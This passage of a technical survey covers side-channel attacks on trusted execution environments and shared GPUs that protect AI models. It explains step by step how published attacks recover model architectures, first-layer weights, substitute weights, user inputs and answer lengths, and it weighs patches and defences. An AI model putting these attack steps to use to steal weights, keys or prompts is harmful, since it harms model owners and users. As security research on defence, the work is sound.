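To use TELESCOPE, an attacker must control the host, and the processor must have hyper-threading enabled. An ordinary tenant can't access the counters or choose which thread to run on. Intel does not appear to have published a fix.

### 675 years for the weights, five seconds for a key

A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each consists of 1.12 trillion bits. Reading them at 52.6 bits per second would take about 675 years. Smaller secrets would take far less time.

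| Secret | Size in bits | Time at 52.6 bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| 256-bit encryption key | 256 | 5 seconds |
| Prompt of 1,000 characters | 8,000 | 2.5 minutes |
| Adapter with 20 million 16-bit weights | 320 million | 70 days |
| Model with 70 billion 16-bit weights | 1.12 trillion | 675 years |

These times assume that the attacker knows where the secret is and never has to repeat a measurement. Finding a key in many gigabytes of memory could take far longer than reading it. A secret may also disappear before the attacker reads it, as a prompt can once the model has answered. An attack that depends on a gadget works only while the victim keeps running the code that contains it.

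The 675-year estimate also leaves out factors that would help an attacker. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so someone who controlled 1,000 hosts serving it could read a different part on each and finish in about eight months. Storing the model at four bits per weight would cut the time on one host to about 169 years. However, if the weights are kept in GPU memory, an attack on the CPU's memory can reach them only while the server is loading them.

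Peak leak rates can be misleading. CacheOut reports a peak of 2.85 KiB per second, which would leak the 70-billion-weight model in about a year and a half. But its test between virtual machines took 377 seconds to leak 1,504 bytes, or about 32 bits per second, which is slower than TELESCOPE. The rate was lower because of noise and the many repetitions that each byte needs.

An attacker who copies the encrypted weight file from storage and leaks its key from the TEE can decrypt the whole model, however large it is. Copying the file may be easy for someone who already controls the host. Leaking a key is also closer to what researchers have demonstrated than leaking the weights directly. Van Schaik and colleagues collected the data for a 4,096-bit RSA key from another virtual machine in about 24 seconds and reconstructed the key in another 95 seconds. SKYFALL obtained a disk-encryption key despite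 SEV-SNP.

An attacker can still recover a key after misreading a few of its bits. If two of the 256 bits are wrong, there are only 32,640 pairs to try, and a computer can test them almost instantly against the encrypted file.

The owner's best protection here is to expose the key for as short a time as possible. A server needs it only while loading the weights and can erase it afterwards. However, a hostile host can restart the virtual machine, forcing it to load the weights again and creating another chance to catch the key. Changing the key later doesn't protect a file that the attacker has already copied. The owner's key service could at least detect frequent restarts from the repeated requests for the key and refuse to release it.

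### Patches, clearing and disabled threads

Microcode updates can repair a flaw without new hardware, but their protection may depend on who controls the machine. In November 2019, Intel released an update that let operating systems turn off TSX on its newer chips, which stopped some versions of CacheOut. This didn't protect SGX enclaves, because a malicious operating system could turn TSX back on. Intel promised an update for the underlying cause in June 2020.

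A patch can also require action from the tenant. For the TSA flaws on Zen 5, Google's customers have to install a fixed operating system kernel and then fully stop and start their virtual machine, because restarting only the operating system isn't enough. In mid-November 2026, Debian had fixed the newest variant only in its unstable branch.

Clearing the buffers works if it removes every copy of the data at every switch between tenants. CacheOut succeeded because Intel's method cleared the buffers but not the cache behind them. When van Schaik and colleagues also flushed the innermost cache, the leak between programs taking turns on one thread disappeared. SKYFALL exploited a switch at which the clearing didn't happen. An attacker can also benefit from the clearing instruction by first using it to remove unwanted data from the buffers. In one test, this raised CacheOut's useful leak rate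 from 27 to 81 bytes per second.

Clearing buffers when a core switches workloads can't protect two tenants on the same core's hardware threads, because they run at the same time. The operator can disable the second thread or give both threads to one customer. Disabling it would also remove the thread from which TELESCOPE reads the counters, but a hostile host could ignore a rule that gives both to one customer. Neither measure stops TSA-L1, which works between workloads that take turns. Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues point out in *StackWarp* that clouds renting SEV-SNP machines to several tenants still leave hardware threads enabled.

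Both defences reduce performance by an amount that depends on the workload. Clearing the buffers causes a larger slowdown when a core switches more often between different parties' code. Disabling a thread causes the largest slowdown when two threads would have kept the core busier than one. AMD gives no general figure for the slowdown from its TSA fixes. It says they may affect performance and leaves administrators to weigh the risk.

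### Blurring the performance counters

Before Zen 5, AMD let the host read performance counters while an SEV-SNP virtual machine ran. Intel hides the counts, but this also has a drawback, because operators use them to balance load and detect malicious programs, which may run inside a TEE.

*TEEcorrelate*, by Weissteiner, Rauscher and colleagues, proposes giving the host delayed and inexact event counts. The processor would update the host's copy only after the virtual machine had executed many instructions, for example a million. An attacker who interrupts the virtual machine after every instruction would then see no change most of the time. Each reported count could also be up to 1,024 events above or below the true one with the default settings. The host could still read the counters hundreds of times per second and follow the general trend.

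Without the defence, published attacks on RSA keys, one-time passwords and a newer encryption scheme took between less than a second and about seven minutes. The team calculated that with it, they would take between one day and more than two years, even if the attacker knew everything about the system except the secret.

TEEcorrelate's estimated overhead is less than 0.09%, calculated for hypothetical AMD hardware because no processor contains it. Weissteiner and colleagues expect that it would need only a few new registers and some adjustments to how a processor switches between the host and a TEE. To stop TELESCOPE as well, TEEcorrelate would have to blur the counters that cover a whole core, because those expose a protected machine's activity through the neighbouring thread.

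## Recovering a model's architecture and weights

Reading weights out of processor buffers is slow, so researchers have also tried to infer them from side effects of the model's computation. This is harder than inferring a prompt, because a dense matrix multiplication reads every weight in the same order regardless of its value. Changing a weight from 0.3 to 0.7 changes the result, but the processor still accesses the same memory addresses and runs the same instructions in the same order.

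The access pattern reveals the sizes of the layers, which may be worth stealing on their own. The steps between the multiplications are also not always as uniform as the multiplications themselves. AMD's memory encryption has also revealed when a result repeats.

### The architecture

A model's architecture is the number, type and size of its layers. Developers of closed models often keep it secret, and many methods for stealing weights only work if the attacker already knows it.

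*Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2020) is an early attack that recovers a model's architecture. Fast matrix libraries cut large matrices into blocks that fit in the caches, then process the blocks in nested loops. An attacker who counts the iterations of each loop can work out the dimensions of the matrices, and from those the sizes of the layers. The attack counted them using Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe, running as an ordinary program on the victim's machine with no TEE involved. The attacker must know the multiplication routine, and Flush+Reload doesn't work against SGX enclaves.

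Park, Kong and colleagues, in *DNN Latency Sequencing* (2026), recovered the architectures of models in SGX enclaves by single-stepping the enclaves, or running them one instruction at a time. Their attacker controls the operating system and can therefore set the processor's timer to interrupt the enclave just after it starts running. The attacker records how long the one instruction took, then resumes the enclave until the next interrupt. If the timer goes off too early, no instruction finishes, but the attacker can recognise these empty steps because the processor marks a page of code as "accessed" only when an instruction on it has run.

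One instruction's timing says almost nothing, since most instructions take only a few clock cycles. A long series of timings is more distinctive, because each function in a machine-learning library runs its own sequence of instructions. The attack uses this in stages:

1. The attacker builds 300 random models with the victim's library, single-steps them, and trains a neural network to recognise which function produced each stretch of timings.
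2. The attacker single-steps the victim 50 times and averages the timings to reduce noise.
3. The order of the functions shows the type of each layer. A convolutional layer, for example, calls different functions from a fully connected one.
4. Within a function, the number of times a loop repeats gives a size, such as the number of outputs.

The attacker must know which library and version the victim uses and be able to start the model repeatedly. Park and colleagues tested 100 random models with each of three libraries on an Intel Core i7-10700 desktop processor. They counted the layers correctly every time. Most errors were in details such as the window size of a pooling layer, which shrinks an image by summarising small patches of it.

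| Library | Average share of architecture recovered | Worst model | Pooling window correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darknet | 97.3% | 75.0% | 71% |
| TensorFlow Lite | 96.4% | 68.2% | 58% |
| ONNX Runtime | 93.6% | 65.5% | 72% |

All of these were small networks for classifying images. The team also attacked two well-known designs, one of which, LeNet, has only five layers with weights. Knowing its architecture made it easier to fool. Of the images the researchers altered to mislead a copy with the recovered architecture, 57.8% also misled the original, compared with 34.0% for the best standard architecture they tried as a substitute.

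Intel's defence for SGX is AEX-Notify, which runs a small piece of trusted code each time an enclave resumes. That code fetches the pages the next instruction needs, so the instruction finishes quickly and an attacker's timer can no longer reliably stop the enclave after exactly one instruction. Intel's development kit supports AEX-Notify from version 2.22. According to Park and colleagues, most other tools for building enclaves, including Gramine, don't support it yet.

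The method needs only a list of timings, so it should work on any TEE that a host can single-step. It would be slow on TDX, where Rauscher and colleagues needed 3.7 milliseconds per step. The Darknet recordings averaged about four million measurements, so one recording of that length would take around four hours at that rate, and the attack as tested uses 50 recordings.

### Weights from activation functions

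Between matrix multiplications, a network applies an activation function to each neuron's total. Many of these functions use the exponential, and standard implementations of the exponential treat some inputs as special cases. If the input is so large that the result won't fit in the number format, the code returns early. An attacker who can count instructions can tell which case occurred.

*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) uses this to measure weights. In Intel's math library for SGX, the exponential function overflows at inputs above about 88.72. Suppose a neuron multiplies the attacker's input by a secret weight and passes the result to the exponential. The attacker tries larger and smaller inputs until finding the one at which the function switches from its normal case to overflow. If that happens at 3.2164, the weight must be 88.72168 ÷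 3.2164, or about 27.58.

Real neurons add up several inputs and a constant called the bias. For a neuron with two inputs *i*₁ and *i*₂, each switching point gives an equation:

*i*₁*w*₁ + *i*₂*w*₂ + *b* = threshold

The attacker needs three switching points with different inputs to solve for the three unknowns (*w*₁, *w*₂ and *b*). These points must involve more than one threshold, because the equations don't give usable results if every right-hand side is the same. The attacker can use another threshold that the exponential has for very negative inputs.

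The attack targets a network that predicts insurance costs, running in an SGX enclave with a slimmed-down version of TensorFlow. The network has 11 inputs and 100 neurons in its first layer, so that layer has 1,100 weights and 100 biases. The attacker has full control of the operating system, single-steps the enclave, and can send the network any numbers as input, but doesn't need to see its output.

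The attack recovered all 1,200 values. After 20 rounds of narrowing down each switching point, the average error was below 1%, though a few values were far off. After 25 rounds, the average error was about 0.05% and the worst was about 26%. Twenty rounds for each of 12 equations and 100 neurons require 24,000 runs of the network, plus some for calibration. In a log that Spielman and colleagues printed, 1,439 runs took 953 seconds. At that pace, the whole layer would take about four and a half hours.

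Deeper layers are much harder to attack because the attacker can't choose their inputs freely. For example, the sigmoid, a common activation function, only produces values between 0 and 1, which may never push the next layer's neurons past a threshold. In a smaller network with two inputs, the team recovered the first layer but not the second. For one second-layer neuron, they had 35 equations and only five unknowns, but couldn't tell which thresholds were positive and which were negative.

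Whether a given model leaks depends on details that few developers check. Spielman and colleagues looked at common activation functions in several libraries:

- ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, didn't leak in TensorFlow's version for small devices under the usual compiler settings. It did leak when they turned the compiler's optimisations off.
- PyTorch's sigmoid leaked because it calls the standard exponential.
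- PyTorch's softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, was safe on processors with certain vector instructions. However, an SGX enclave usually has to ask the host which instructions the processor supports, so a hostile host could lie and make the enclave use the leaky version.

The safe versions were safe by accident, since their developers had avoided branches for speed. This suggests that the leak can be fixed with little overhead. AEX-Notify would also stop attackers from counting instructions exactly, but it would not prevent leaks through page faults.

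A model's multiplications can leak a little about its weights if their duration depends on the values multiplied. THOR, an attack from 2025, exploits such a timing difference in Intel's AMX matrix unit. It needs no special privileges and takes up to 50 minutes to find which of the weights attached to 64 inputs are zero. It doesn't recover the values of the nonzero weights, which make up nearly all of a typical language model.

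### Equal values produce equal ciphertext

Memory encryption in current server TEEs is deterministic, meaning that the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The processor encrypts memory in blocks of 16 bytes. For each block, it computes a mask *m* that depends only on the address. It combines the value *v* with the mask, encrypts the result with a function *P*, and applies the mask again:

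*c* = *P*(*v* ⊕ *m*) ⊕ *m*

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which compares two strings of bits and gives 1 wherever they differ. Applying the same mask twice cancels it out. The mask makes equal values at different addresses look different, but it doesn't hide whether two values written one after the other to the same address are equal.

Suppose a program fills a block with zeros and later writes a result *v* to it. The two ciphertexts are:

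*c*₁ = *P*(0 ⊕ *m*) ⊕ *m*

*c*₂ = *P*(*v* ⊕ *m*) ⊕ *m*

If *c*₁ and *c*₂ are equal, cancelling the outer mask on both sides leaves *P*(0 ⊕ *m*) = *P*(*v* ⊕ *m*). Decryption has to be possible, so *P* never turns two different inputs into the same output, and *v* must be zero. If the ciphertexts differ, *v* is not zero. The host can therefore tell whether *v* is zero without knowing the key, the mask or anything else about *P*.

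Researchers first used the ciphertext side channel against cryptographic software on AMD's SEV. In such software, a single bit of a key can determine whether a stored value changes. Data-oblivious code doesn't prevent this leak.

Two results with many decimal places are rarely identical, but activation functions make repeats common in neural networks. ReLU produces many zeros, and programs often write its results to memory they have just filled with zeros. A block holds four 32-bit numbers, so if it doesn't change after the write, the host learns that all four neurons' totals were zero or negative.

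This is still weak evidence about the weights. The network loads them before inference starts, and the host observes only the results computed from them. Each unchanged block shows that certain weighted sums weren't positive, and many different combinations of weights would produce that result.

### Substitute weights and recovered inputs

Yuan, Liu and colleagues, in *HyperTheft* (2024), therefore didn't try to recover the original weights. They generated different weights that do the same job.

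The attacker is a hostile host that records which ciphertexts change while the victim's model runs. It needs to know only the kind of input, such as chest X-rays, and whether the model outputs categories or numbers. It doesn't know the model's architecture or send it any requests. Beforehand, the attacker trains many small networks on similar tasks and records their ciphertext changes. It then trains another network, called a hypernetwork, to turn such a recording into weights for a simple substitute model. Training the hypernetwork takes 30 rounds of about 15 minutes each on one older consumer GPU.

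In the main tests, the victims were image classifiers that distinguished two categories the attacker had never trained on. The substitutes, each built from a single run of the victim, reached 77% to 97% accuracy on test images, compared with 90% to 98% for the victims. Guessing would be right about half the time, so a substitute at the low end of that range is a rather poor copy. Results were best on handwritten digits and weaker on photographs.

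For ten categories, the attacker needs at least ten runs, one per category, and builds a separate substitute for each category. A simple substitute was right 68% to 73% of the time. Generating 21 variants and combining their votes raised accuracy to between 91% and 94%.

The stolen weights are also a useful starting point for further training. An attacker who can query the victim might use its answers as labels to train a copy. To match the victim's accuracy, Yuan and colleagues needed about 15% as many labelled images as its own training set when they started from the generated weights, compared with at least 80% when they started from scratch.

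They argue that recovering the exact weights would be impractical anyway, because a few wrong values among ten million can ruin a network. This probably overstates the difficulty. The figure comes from attacks that deliberately change the weights where errors do the most damage, whereas developers routinely round all of a model's weights to save memory and lose little accuracy. The stronger reason recovery is impractical is that most of the weights don't leak.

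The same channel can expose what a user sends to the model. Yuan, Liu and colleagues, in *CIPHERSTEAL* (2025), recovered images and short videos. The attacker does need to query the victim's model with known images to learn how they change its ciphertext. A neural network then turns a new recording into a blurred picture, and the attacker uses an image generator to search for a realistic picture that would blur in the same way.

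A generator can invent convincing details, so the researchers tested whether each recovered picture resembled the real input by comparing it with 100 candidates of the same category, including the original. For photographs of faces processed in PyTorch, the original was the closest match 70.1% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. None of the people had appeared in the attacker's data. The figure rose to 87.3% when the researchers compiled the network into a standalone program with Glow, because the compiled program reuses memory more compactly and so repeats values more often.

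CipherSteal offers another way to copy a model if its owner trains it inside the TEE. The attacker recovers the training images and uses them to train a new network. With handwritten digits in PyTorch, the copy gave the same answer as the original for 97.8% of test images.

Both studies have limited evidence from real hardware. The most precise recording tool, SEV-Step, didn't work with the AMD firmware the teams needed, so they simulated its output for most models. They found that the simulation matched SEV-Step on programs that both could handle. For the larger vision transformers, they used CipherLeak, a coarser tool that logs only the last write to a page. CipherSteal's results were much weaker with this tool. With digits in PyTorch, the original was the closest match 38% of the time.

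### Which processors hide the ciphertext

The host can use this channel only if it can read the encrypted memory, and newer processors can prevent that.

| TEE | Can the host's software read the ciphertext? |
|---|---|
| Intel SGX | No |
| Intel TDX | No, it receives zeros |
| AMD SEV-SNP before Zen 5 | Yes |
| AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | Not if the hiding feature is on |

AMD's hiding feature is optional, and a hostile operator has good reason to leave it off, so it protects customers only if they can confirm through attestation that it is on. It also depends on the rest of SEV-SNP working, and the Mior attack succeeded even with hiding turned on.

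The encryption is still deterministic even when software can't read the ciphertext, so someone with physical access could watch the wires between processor and memory and see the same repeats. This also applies to TDX and to SGX on recent server chips. Older SGX processors used encryption that produced a new ciphertext for each write, but it doesn't scale to very large memories.

On older AMD servers, customers have to rely on software defences. The CipherSteal paper suggests filling unused memory with random values instead of zeros, so that a zero result no longer matches what was there before. Programs could also keep more intermediate results in registers, or combine neighbouring steps so that fewer results reach memory. TVM, one compiler examined in the paper, already merges ReLU with the step before it, which removed many of these matches. Others appeared when the program later copied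 the zeros elsewhere.

Both papers also propose adding a little random noise to each result before the program stores it, so that every write produces a new ciphertext. Neural networks usually tolerate small errors, so this could add little overhead. Yuan and colleagues didn't build it, and they note that someone would have to find a level of noise that protects the data without reducing accuracy.

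### Models split between a TEE and an ordinary GPU

Some designs protect only part of a model, usually because the owner has no GPU with a confidential mode. The CPU's TEE holds the most sensitive layers, and an ordinary GPU runs the rest. A hostile host can read everything on that GPU.

In the simplest way of splitting a model between a TEE and a GPU, the layers on the GPU are public, so the attacker already has most of the model's weights. HyperTheft tested this with vision transformers whose attention layers, which relate different areas of an image, were in the TEE. The attacker could infer the architecture of the hidden layers from the visible ones. With generated replacements for the hidden layers, the model reached 78% to 97% accuracy on two-category tasks, about the same as for the smaller networks.

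Other designs put all the heavy multiplication on the GPU but disguise the weights, for instance by shuffling and rescaling their rows. The TEE knows how to undo the disguise. It also hides the data it sends, by adding a random mask *r* to each vector *x*. The GPU multiplies the masked vector by the disguised weights *W*:

*W*(*x* + *r*) = *Wx* + *Wr*

The TEE subtracts *Wr* to recover *Wx*. But computing *Wr* takes as much work as computing *Wx* directly, which the TEE is meant to avoid, so it has to prepare *Wr* in advance. Designers may be tempted to prepare only a few masks and reuse them in different combinations.

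In February 2026, researchers published an attack on systems that leave disguised weights on an untrusted GPU. Reusing masks can expose the data they hide. If an attacker sends the same input twice, the GPU receives *x* + *r*₁ and then *x* + *r*₂, and subtracting one from the other leaves only a mixture of masks. Suppose the TEE mixes ten fixed masks and the vectors have 4,096 numbers. About 11 repetitions are enough to identify the ten directions in which the masks can move a vector. The attacker can then ignore those directions and see the data unmasked in the remaining 4,086.

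Shuffled weights have a similar weakness if the secret model was adapted from a public one. Adapting a model usually changes its weights only slightly, so an attacker could match the disguised rows to the public ones. The design is supposed to resist an attacker who controls the host, but such an attacker can read the GPU's memory and carry out these attacks without breaking the TEE or using a side channel.

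### What the attacks would need for a large language model

None of these papers recovers the architecture or weights of a large language model running entirely inside a TEE.

| Attack | What it recovers | Models tested | Attacker | TEE in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache Telepathy | Architecture | Image classifiers | Program on the same machine | None |
| DNN Latency Sequencing | Architecture | Small image classifiers | Host, able to run the model | SGX |
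| Spielman and colleagues | 1,200 first-layer values | Network with 11 inputs | Host, able to choose inputs | SGX |
| HyperTheft | Substitute weights | Mainly image classifiers | Host | SEV, mostly simulated |
| CipherSteal | Images and videos | Image and video networks | Host, able to send requests | SEV, mostly simulated |

The architecture is probably the easiest target. Many companies build on public models, whose architecture is already known. Even for other models, the host may not need to single-step the run. If the model runs on the CPU, page-fault tracing can show how many pages each layer's weights fill and how often the pattern repeats. Single-stepping a whole run would be very slow, since a model with eight billion weights performs about eight billion multiplications for each token. Even if each instruction handled 16 of them, one token would take 500 million steps, or about three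 weeks at the speed Rauscher and colleagues achieved on TDX.

The attack on activation functions is much further from working. It depends on sending a network arbitrary numbers, but a language model's user can only choose tokens, and each token selects a fixed row of the embedding table. The model then rescales these vectors before each layer, which Spielman and colleagues expect would block their fast search. The number of runs would also be a problem. One feed-forward matrix in Llama 3.1 8B connects 4,096 inputs to 14,336 neurons, so recovering it at 20 runs per unknown would take about 1.2 billion runs, and the model has dozens of such matrices. Spielman and colleagues leave transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to future work.

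HyperTheft doesn't scale easily to language models either, because it builds a separate substitute for every category, and a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of perhaps 128,000. An attacker would need a different way to describe the model's behaviour and a substitute large enough to reproduce it. Recovering text through the ciphertext seems more plausible. Yuan and colleagues argue that text should be technically easier to recover than video, but they didn't test this.

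All five attacks also observe computation on a CPU. When the whole model runs on a GPU, the host can't interrupt the matrix multiplications after each instruction or compare their results in the CPU's encrypted memory, so an attacker would have to find leaks in the GPU itself.

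## Leaks between tenants who share GPUs or host memory

Even when the whole model runs on a GPU, tenants may share parts of that GPU, the links between GPUs, or the main memory that all GPUs in a server use. Researchers without administrator rights have used all three to spy on other tenants. They learned which program or model another tenant was running and how long the model's answers were, but recovered no text or weights. None reported testing with the GPU's confidential mode switched on.

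### What confidential mode protects and turns off

NVIDIA introduced confidential mode with its Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, and kept it in the next generation, Blackwell. The GPU becomes part of a confidential virtual machine, so the server's CPU needs Intel TDX or AMD SEV, as Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain. A Hopper GPU that starts in this mode sets aside a protected region of its memory. The slides *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood* describe four restrictions:

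- A firewall keeps the CPU out of the region and away from most of the GPU's control registers.
- A second firewall keeps out other GPUs connected through NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs.
- The GPU's copy engines must use encryption whenever they read or write outside the region.
- The GPU's compute units can't read or write outside the region at all.

Inside the protected region, the data are unencrypted, so the GPU can compute at full speed. Each transfer between the CPU and GPU needs an extra copy through a bounce buffer, which is unprotected memory that holds only encrypted data. Newer hardware can skip the buffer and give the GPU direct access over an encrypted connection if the CPU, the GPU and any switch between them support it. In the best-configured tests in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), confidential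 mode reduced inference speed by only about 1% to 3%.

Confidential mode also turns off features that could leak information. On the H100, NVIDIA disables all performance counters to prevent side-channel attacks. Developers who need to profile their code can use a separate mode, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation. According to NVIDIA's (2025) August release notes, the usual functions for timing GPU work are also unavailable, as are those for pinning existing CPU memory so that it stays in place for the GPU to use.

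Asad and Grunseid found similar restrictions on Blackwell B200 GPUs and describe them as deliberate protection against timing side channels. The researchers could still read the GPU's global timer, so the restrictions don't remove every clock.

### Whether several tenants can share a confidential GPU

NVIDIA offers several ways to share a GPU outside confidential mode. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides it into hardware partitions for different tenants, while the Multi-Process Service lets several programs use it at once. The 2025 release notes list the Multi-Process Service as unsupported in confidential mode and don't mention MIG. Every confidential mode they describe assigns whole GPUs to a single virtual machine.

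| Confidential mode | GPUs in one virtual machine | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Single GPU (Hopper and Blackwell) | One | None |
| Protected PCIe (Hopper) | Eight, with their four switches | Not encrypted |
| Multiple GPUs (Blackwell) | Up to eight in Asad and Grunseid's tests | Encrypted |

NVIDIA left encryption between GPUs out of the Protected PCIe mode to improve performance. The Blackwell mode in the last row is newer. In August 2025, NVIDIA still allowed only one Blackwell GPU per confidential virtual machine and called the limit temporary.

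In these modes, each confidential GPU belongs to one virtual machine, so no other tenant shares it. According to the same release notes, one server can run several confidential virtual machines, each with its own GPU. Those tenants still share the server's main memory, and the links between GPUs may also connect them.

### Watching traffic between GPUs

A program that runs on several GPUs constantly sends data between them. Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025), in *NVBleed*, showed that another program can observe this traffic in two ways. The first measures contention on the link:

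1. The attacker repeatedly copies a small amount of data, such as 256 bytes, over the link and times each copy.
2. When the victim also sends data over the link, the attacker's copies take longer. Even 4 bytes of competing traffic added more than 10%.
3. A classifier trained on recordings of known programs uses the pattern of delays to identify the victim's program.

The second method reads NVLink's performance counters. Some of these count the data sent by every program on the link, including other users'. In 2019, NVIDIA released a driver that can restrict the counters to administrators, but tenants with their own virtual machine can usually install an older driver.

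The tests used a local server with P100 GPUs and a Google Cloud machine with V100 GPUs. Both GPU models are older than confidential mode. In the first tests, the attacker ran in the same virtual machine as the victim and had to identify which of 18 programs the victim was running. Ten of the programs trained neural networks to recognise handwritten digits. On two of Google's GPUs, the attacker achieved an F1 score of 96.8% using timing alone, where 100% means no missed or false identifications. The score fell to 73.4% when the victim used eight GPUs. The networks were small by current standards, and none was a language model.

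In the second test, Zhang and colleagues put the attacker and victim in separate virtual machines, each with two of the four GPUs on a rented Google machine. The attacker couldn't send data over the victim's link, so it couldn't use contention. But one of the attacker's GPUs had an unused link to one of the victim's, and that link's counters rose and fell with the victim's traffic on a different link. The physical cause is unclear. From these counters, the attacker could tell which of 50 animated characters the victim was rendering, with an F1 score of 88.6%.

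This shows that separate virtual machines don't necessarily hide traffic between GPUs. But the researchers created both virtual machines themselves, so the result isn't evidence that Google places different customers on linked GPUs.

Hopper's confidential modes leave little opportunity for the NVBleed attack between virtual machines. A virtual machine with one GPU sends nothing to other GPUs, and one with all eight shares its links with no other virtual machine. On Blackwell, two confidential virtual machines with several GPUs each might share switches, if operators can divide a server that way. Encryption would hide the contents of their traffic but not its amount, which NVBleed measures. The attacker would still need working counters, which a GPU in confidential mode doesn't provide.

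### Watching memory move on a partitioned GPU

MIG is supposed to separate tenants within one GPU. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) found two leaks across its partitions on NVIDIA's GH200 (Grace Hopper). This module joins an Arm-based CPU and a Hopper GPU. The GPU can read the CPU's memory directly, but more slowly than its own, so the hardware counts how often the GPU reads each 2 MB range of CPU memory. After 256 reads, it signals NVIDIA's driver to move the most recently read part into GPU memory.

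The GPU has only 256 of these counters, arranged in eight sets of 32, and all MIG partitions share them. An attacker can use them to detect a neighbour:

1. The attacker reads one of its own pages almost 256 times, then pauses.
2. If the neighbour reads enough memory that belongs to the same set, the hardware reassigns the attacker's counter and loses the count.
3. The attacker makes the last few reads. If the page moves to GPU memory, the count survived. If it stays where it is, the neighbour was active.

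This method distinguished ten small benchmark programs with about 94% accuracy, but only after the researchers changed the programs to use ordinary CPU memory. Two cooperating programs could also use the counters to exchange 8,500 bits per second, with 1.5% of the bits wrong. An attacker whose code already runs inside the victim's partition could use this channel to send out a 1,000-character prompt in about a second.

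The second leak comes from the driver, which tenants share when each has a container on the same system. The driver handles requests in stages, and other tenants' requests can hold it up:

1. The attacker reads a page until the hardware asks the driver to move it.
2. The attacker keeps reading and counts how many reads it completes before the page moves. On an idle machine, the count is typically 20 to 30.
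3. If a neighbour is starting a program or allocating memory, the driver takes longer and the count rises.
4. The attacker repeats this with new pages, thousands of times per second, and gives the delays to a classifier.

Classifiers trained on the delays identified which of 20 language models a neighbour was running, with 92% to 94% accuracy. The models were small, with at most about three billion weights. When Nazaraliyev and colleagues trained a classifier on one provider's machine and tested it on another's, accuracy fell to 72%. That test relied on the burst of activity while a model loads, so an attacker targeting a service that is already running would have to be present when it restarts.

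The researchers also estimated how many tokens a one-billion-weight Gemma 3 model had processed, counting prompt and answer together. They looked for the signal of the program shutting down after it answered, and converted the elapsed time into a token count. The average error was 4.6 tokens, for answers of 9 to 128 tokens.

This attack would probably be harder against a real service. A serving engine keeps running between requests, so it doesn't give off a shutdown signal after each answer. The test model was also slow, taking about 40 seconds to generate 128 tokens, so an error of 4.6 tokens corresponds to about 1.5 seconds. On a model that generates 100 tokens per second, the same timing error would be about 150 tokens. The test also assumed that the model handled one request at a time.

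NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but doesn't consider them a security issue, arguing that the leak is coarse and that untrusted tenants don't share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues replied that their attack doesn't require a shared NVLink connection, because the contention arises in the driver and in memory management. They are right about this, since neither of their methods measures traffic on the link. NVIDIA's description of the leak as coarse fits the results so far, but the researchers expect finer measurements to be possible if attacker and victim have pages in the same 2 MB range, because both would then raise the same counter. They estimate that the attacker could work out the victim's number of reads to within 5%.

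PAGE404 doesn't apply directly to the confidential modes described in NVIDIA's documents. Its attacker needs a partition on the victim's GPU and must share a driver with the victim, whereas a confidential virtual machine has a whole GPU and its own driver. The GH200 also has an Arm CPU, but Nertney and Mandakolathur name only Intel's and AMD's CPU protections as suitable for confidential mode.

The results matter more for cloud companies that rely on MIG alone. Giving each tenant a separate driver may not be enough either. Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite another 2026 attack in which the attacker observed page faults across MIG partitions even when tenants had separate virtual GPUs.

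### Timing main memory from another GPU

Tenants who each have a whole GPU still share main memory. Song, Cao and colleagues (*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, 2026) ran attacker and victim on separate GPUs that had no NVLink between them but used main memory through the same memory controller.

The leak involves the IOMMU, a hardware unit that translates the memory addresses used by devices such as GPUs. It caches recent translations and looks up the others in tables in main memory. A GPU that writes to many different pages causes many such lookups. The attack works as follows:

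1. The attacker's GPU continuously reads a buffer of the attacker's own in main memory and times the reads.
2. The victim's GPU writes data to many pages of main memory while its model generates an answer.
3. The victim's writes and the resulting lookups keep the memory controller busy, so the attacker's reads take longer.
4. When the answer ends, the reads speed up again. The length of the slow period indicates the length of the answer.

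Controlled tests support this explanation. On a workstation, with writes held at 4 GB per second, those spread over a large region slowed the attacker's reads by 80 nanoseconds, while those to a small region didn't slow them. The slowdown disappeared when the researchers turned off the workstation's IOMMU and returned when they turned it back on. On a server with two processors, a victim added 336 nanoseconds to reads that normally took 845 when it shared the attacker's memory controller, but only 0.3 nanoseconds when it used the other controller. Song and colleagues didn't observe the lookups themselves, and they could run the IOMMU test on only one of their three machines.

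The attacker needs no administrator rights, no performance counters and no access to the victim's service. The signal crossed between separate programs, containers and user accounts, but the researchers didn't test separate virtual machines.

The attack mainly targeted models that kept some of their weights in main memory because they didn't fit on the GPU. The researchers calibrated it on one run of the victim's program and tested it on a new run. It worked for five models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. In the best case, the attacker's estimates of answer length had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the true lengths, where 1 means exactly the right order, but the researchers had set those lengths themselves. When the model could end its own answers, up to a limit of 256 tokens, the correlation was 0.71 to 0.80.

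Answer length can also reveal whether a model refused a request, since many models refuse in a sentence or two. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for refusals and ordinary answers, so guessing scores 0.5. The results depended heavily on the model:

| Victim model | Detecting refusals |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.955 on 44 prompts |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.65 and 0.82 on two runs, failure on a third |
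| Llama-3.1-8B | Chance level on one run, failure on two |
| Mistral-7B | No signal, because it rarely refused and its refusals weren't shorter |

### Where the memory attack fails

The correlation of 0.99 covers only runs in which the attacker could tell where each answer began and ended. On the three larger models, the attacker could do so in six of nine new runs. In the other three, the attacker's normal read time drifted, and the program merged several answers or split one into pieces. Answers also merged when the gap between requests was a second or less. With two requests in progress at once, the attacker detected only two periods of activity for 60 requests. A busy service would therefore hide individual answers from this version of the attack.

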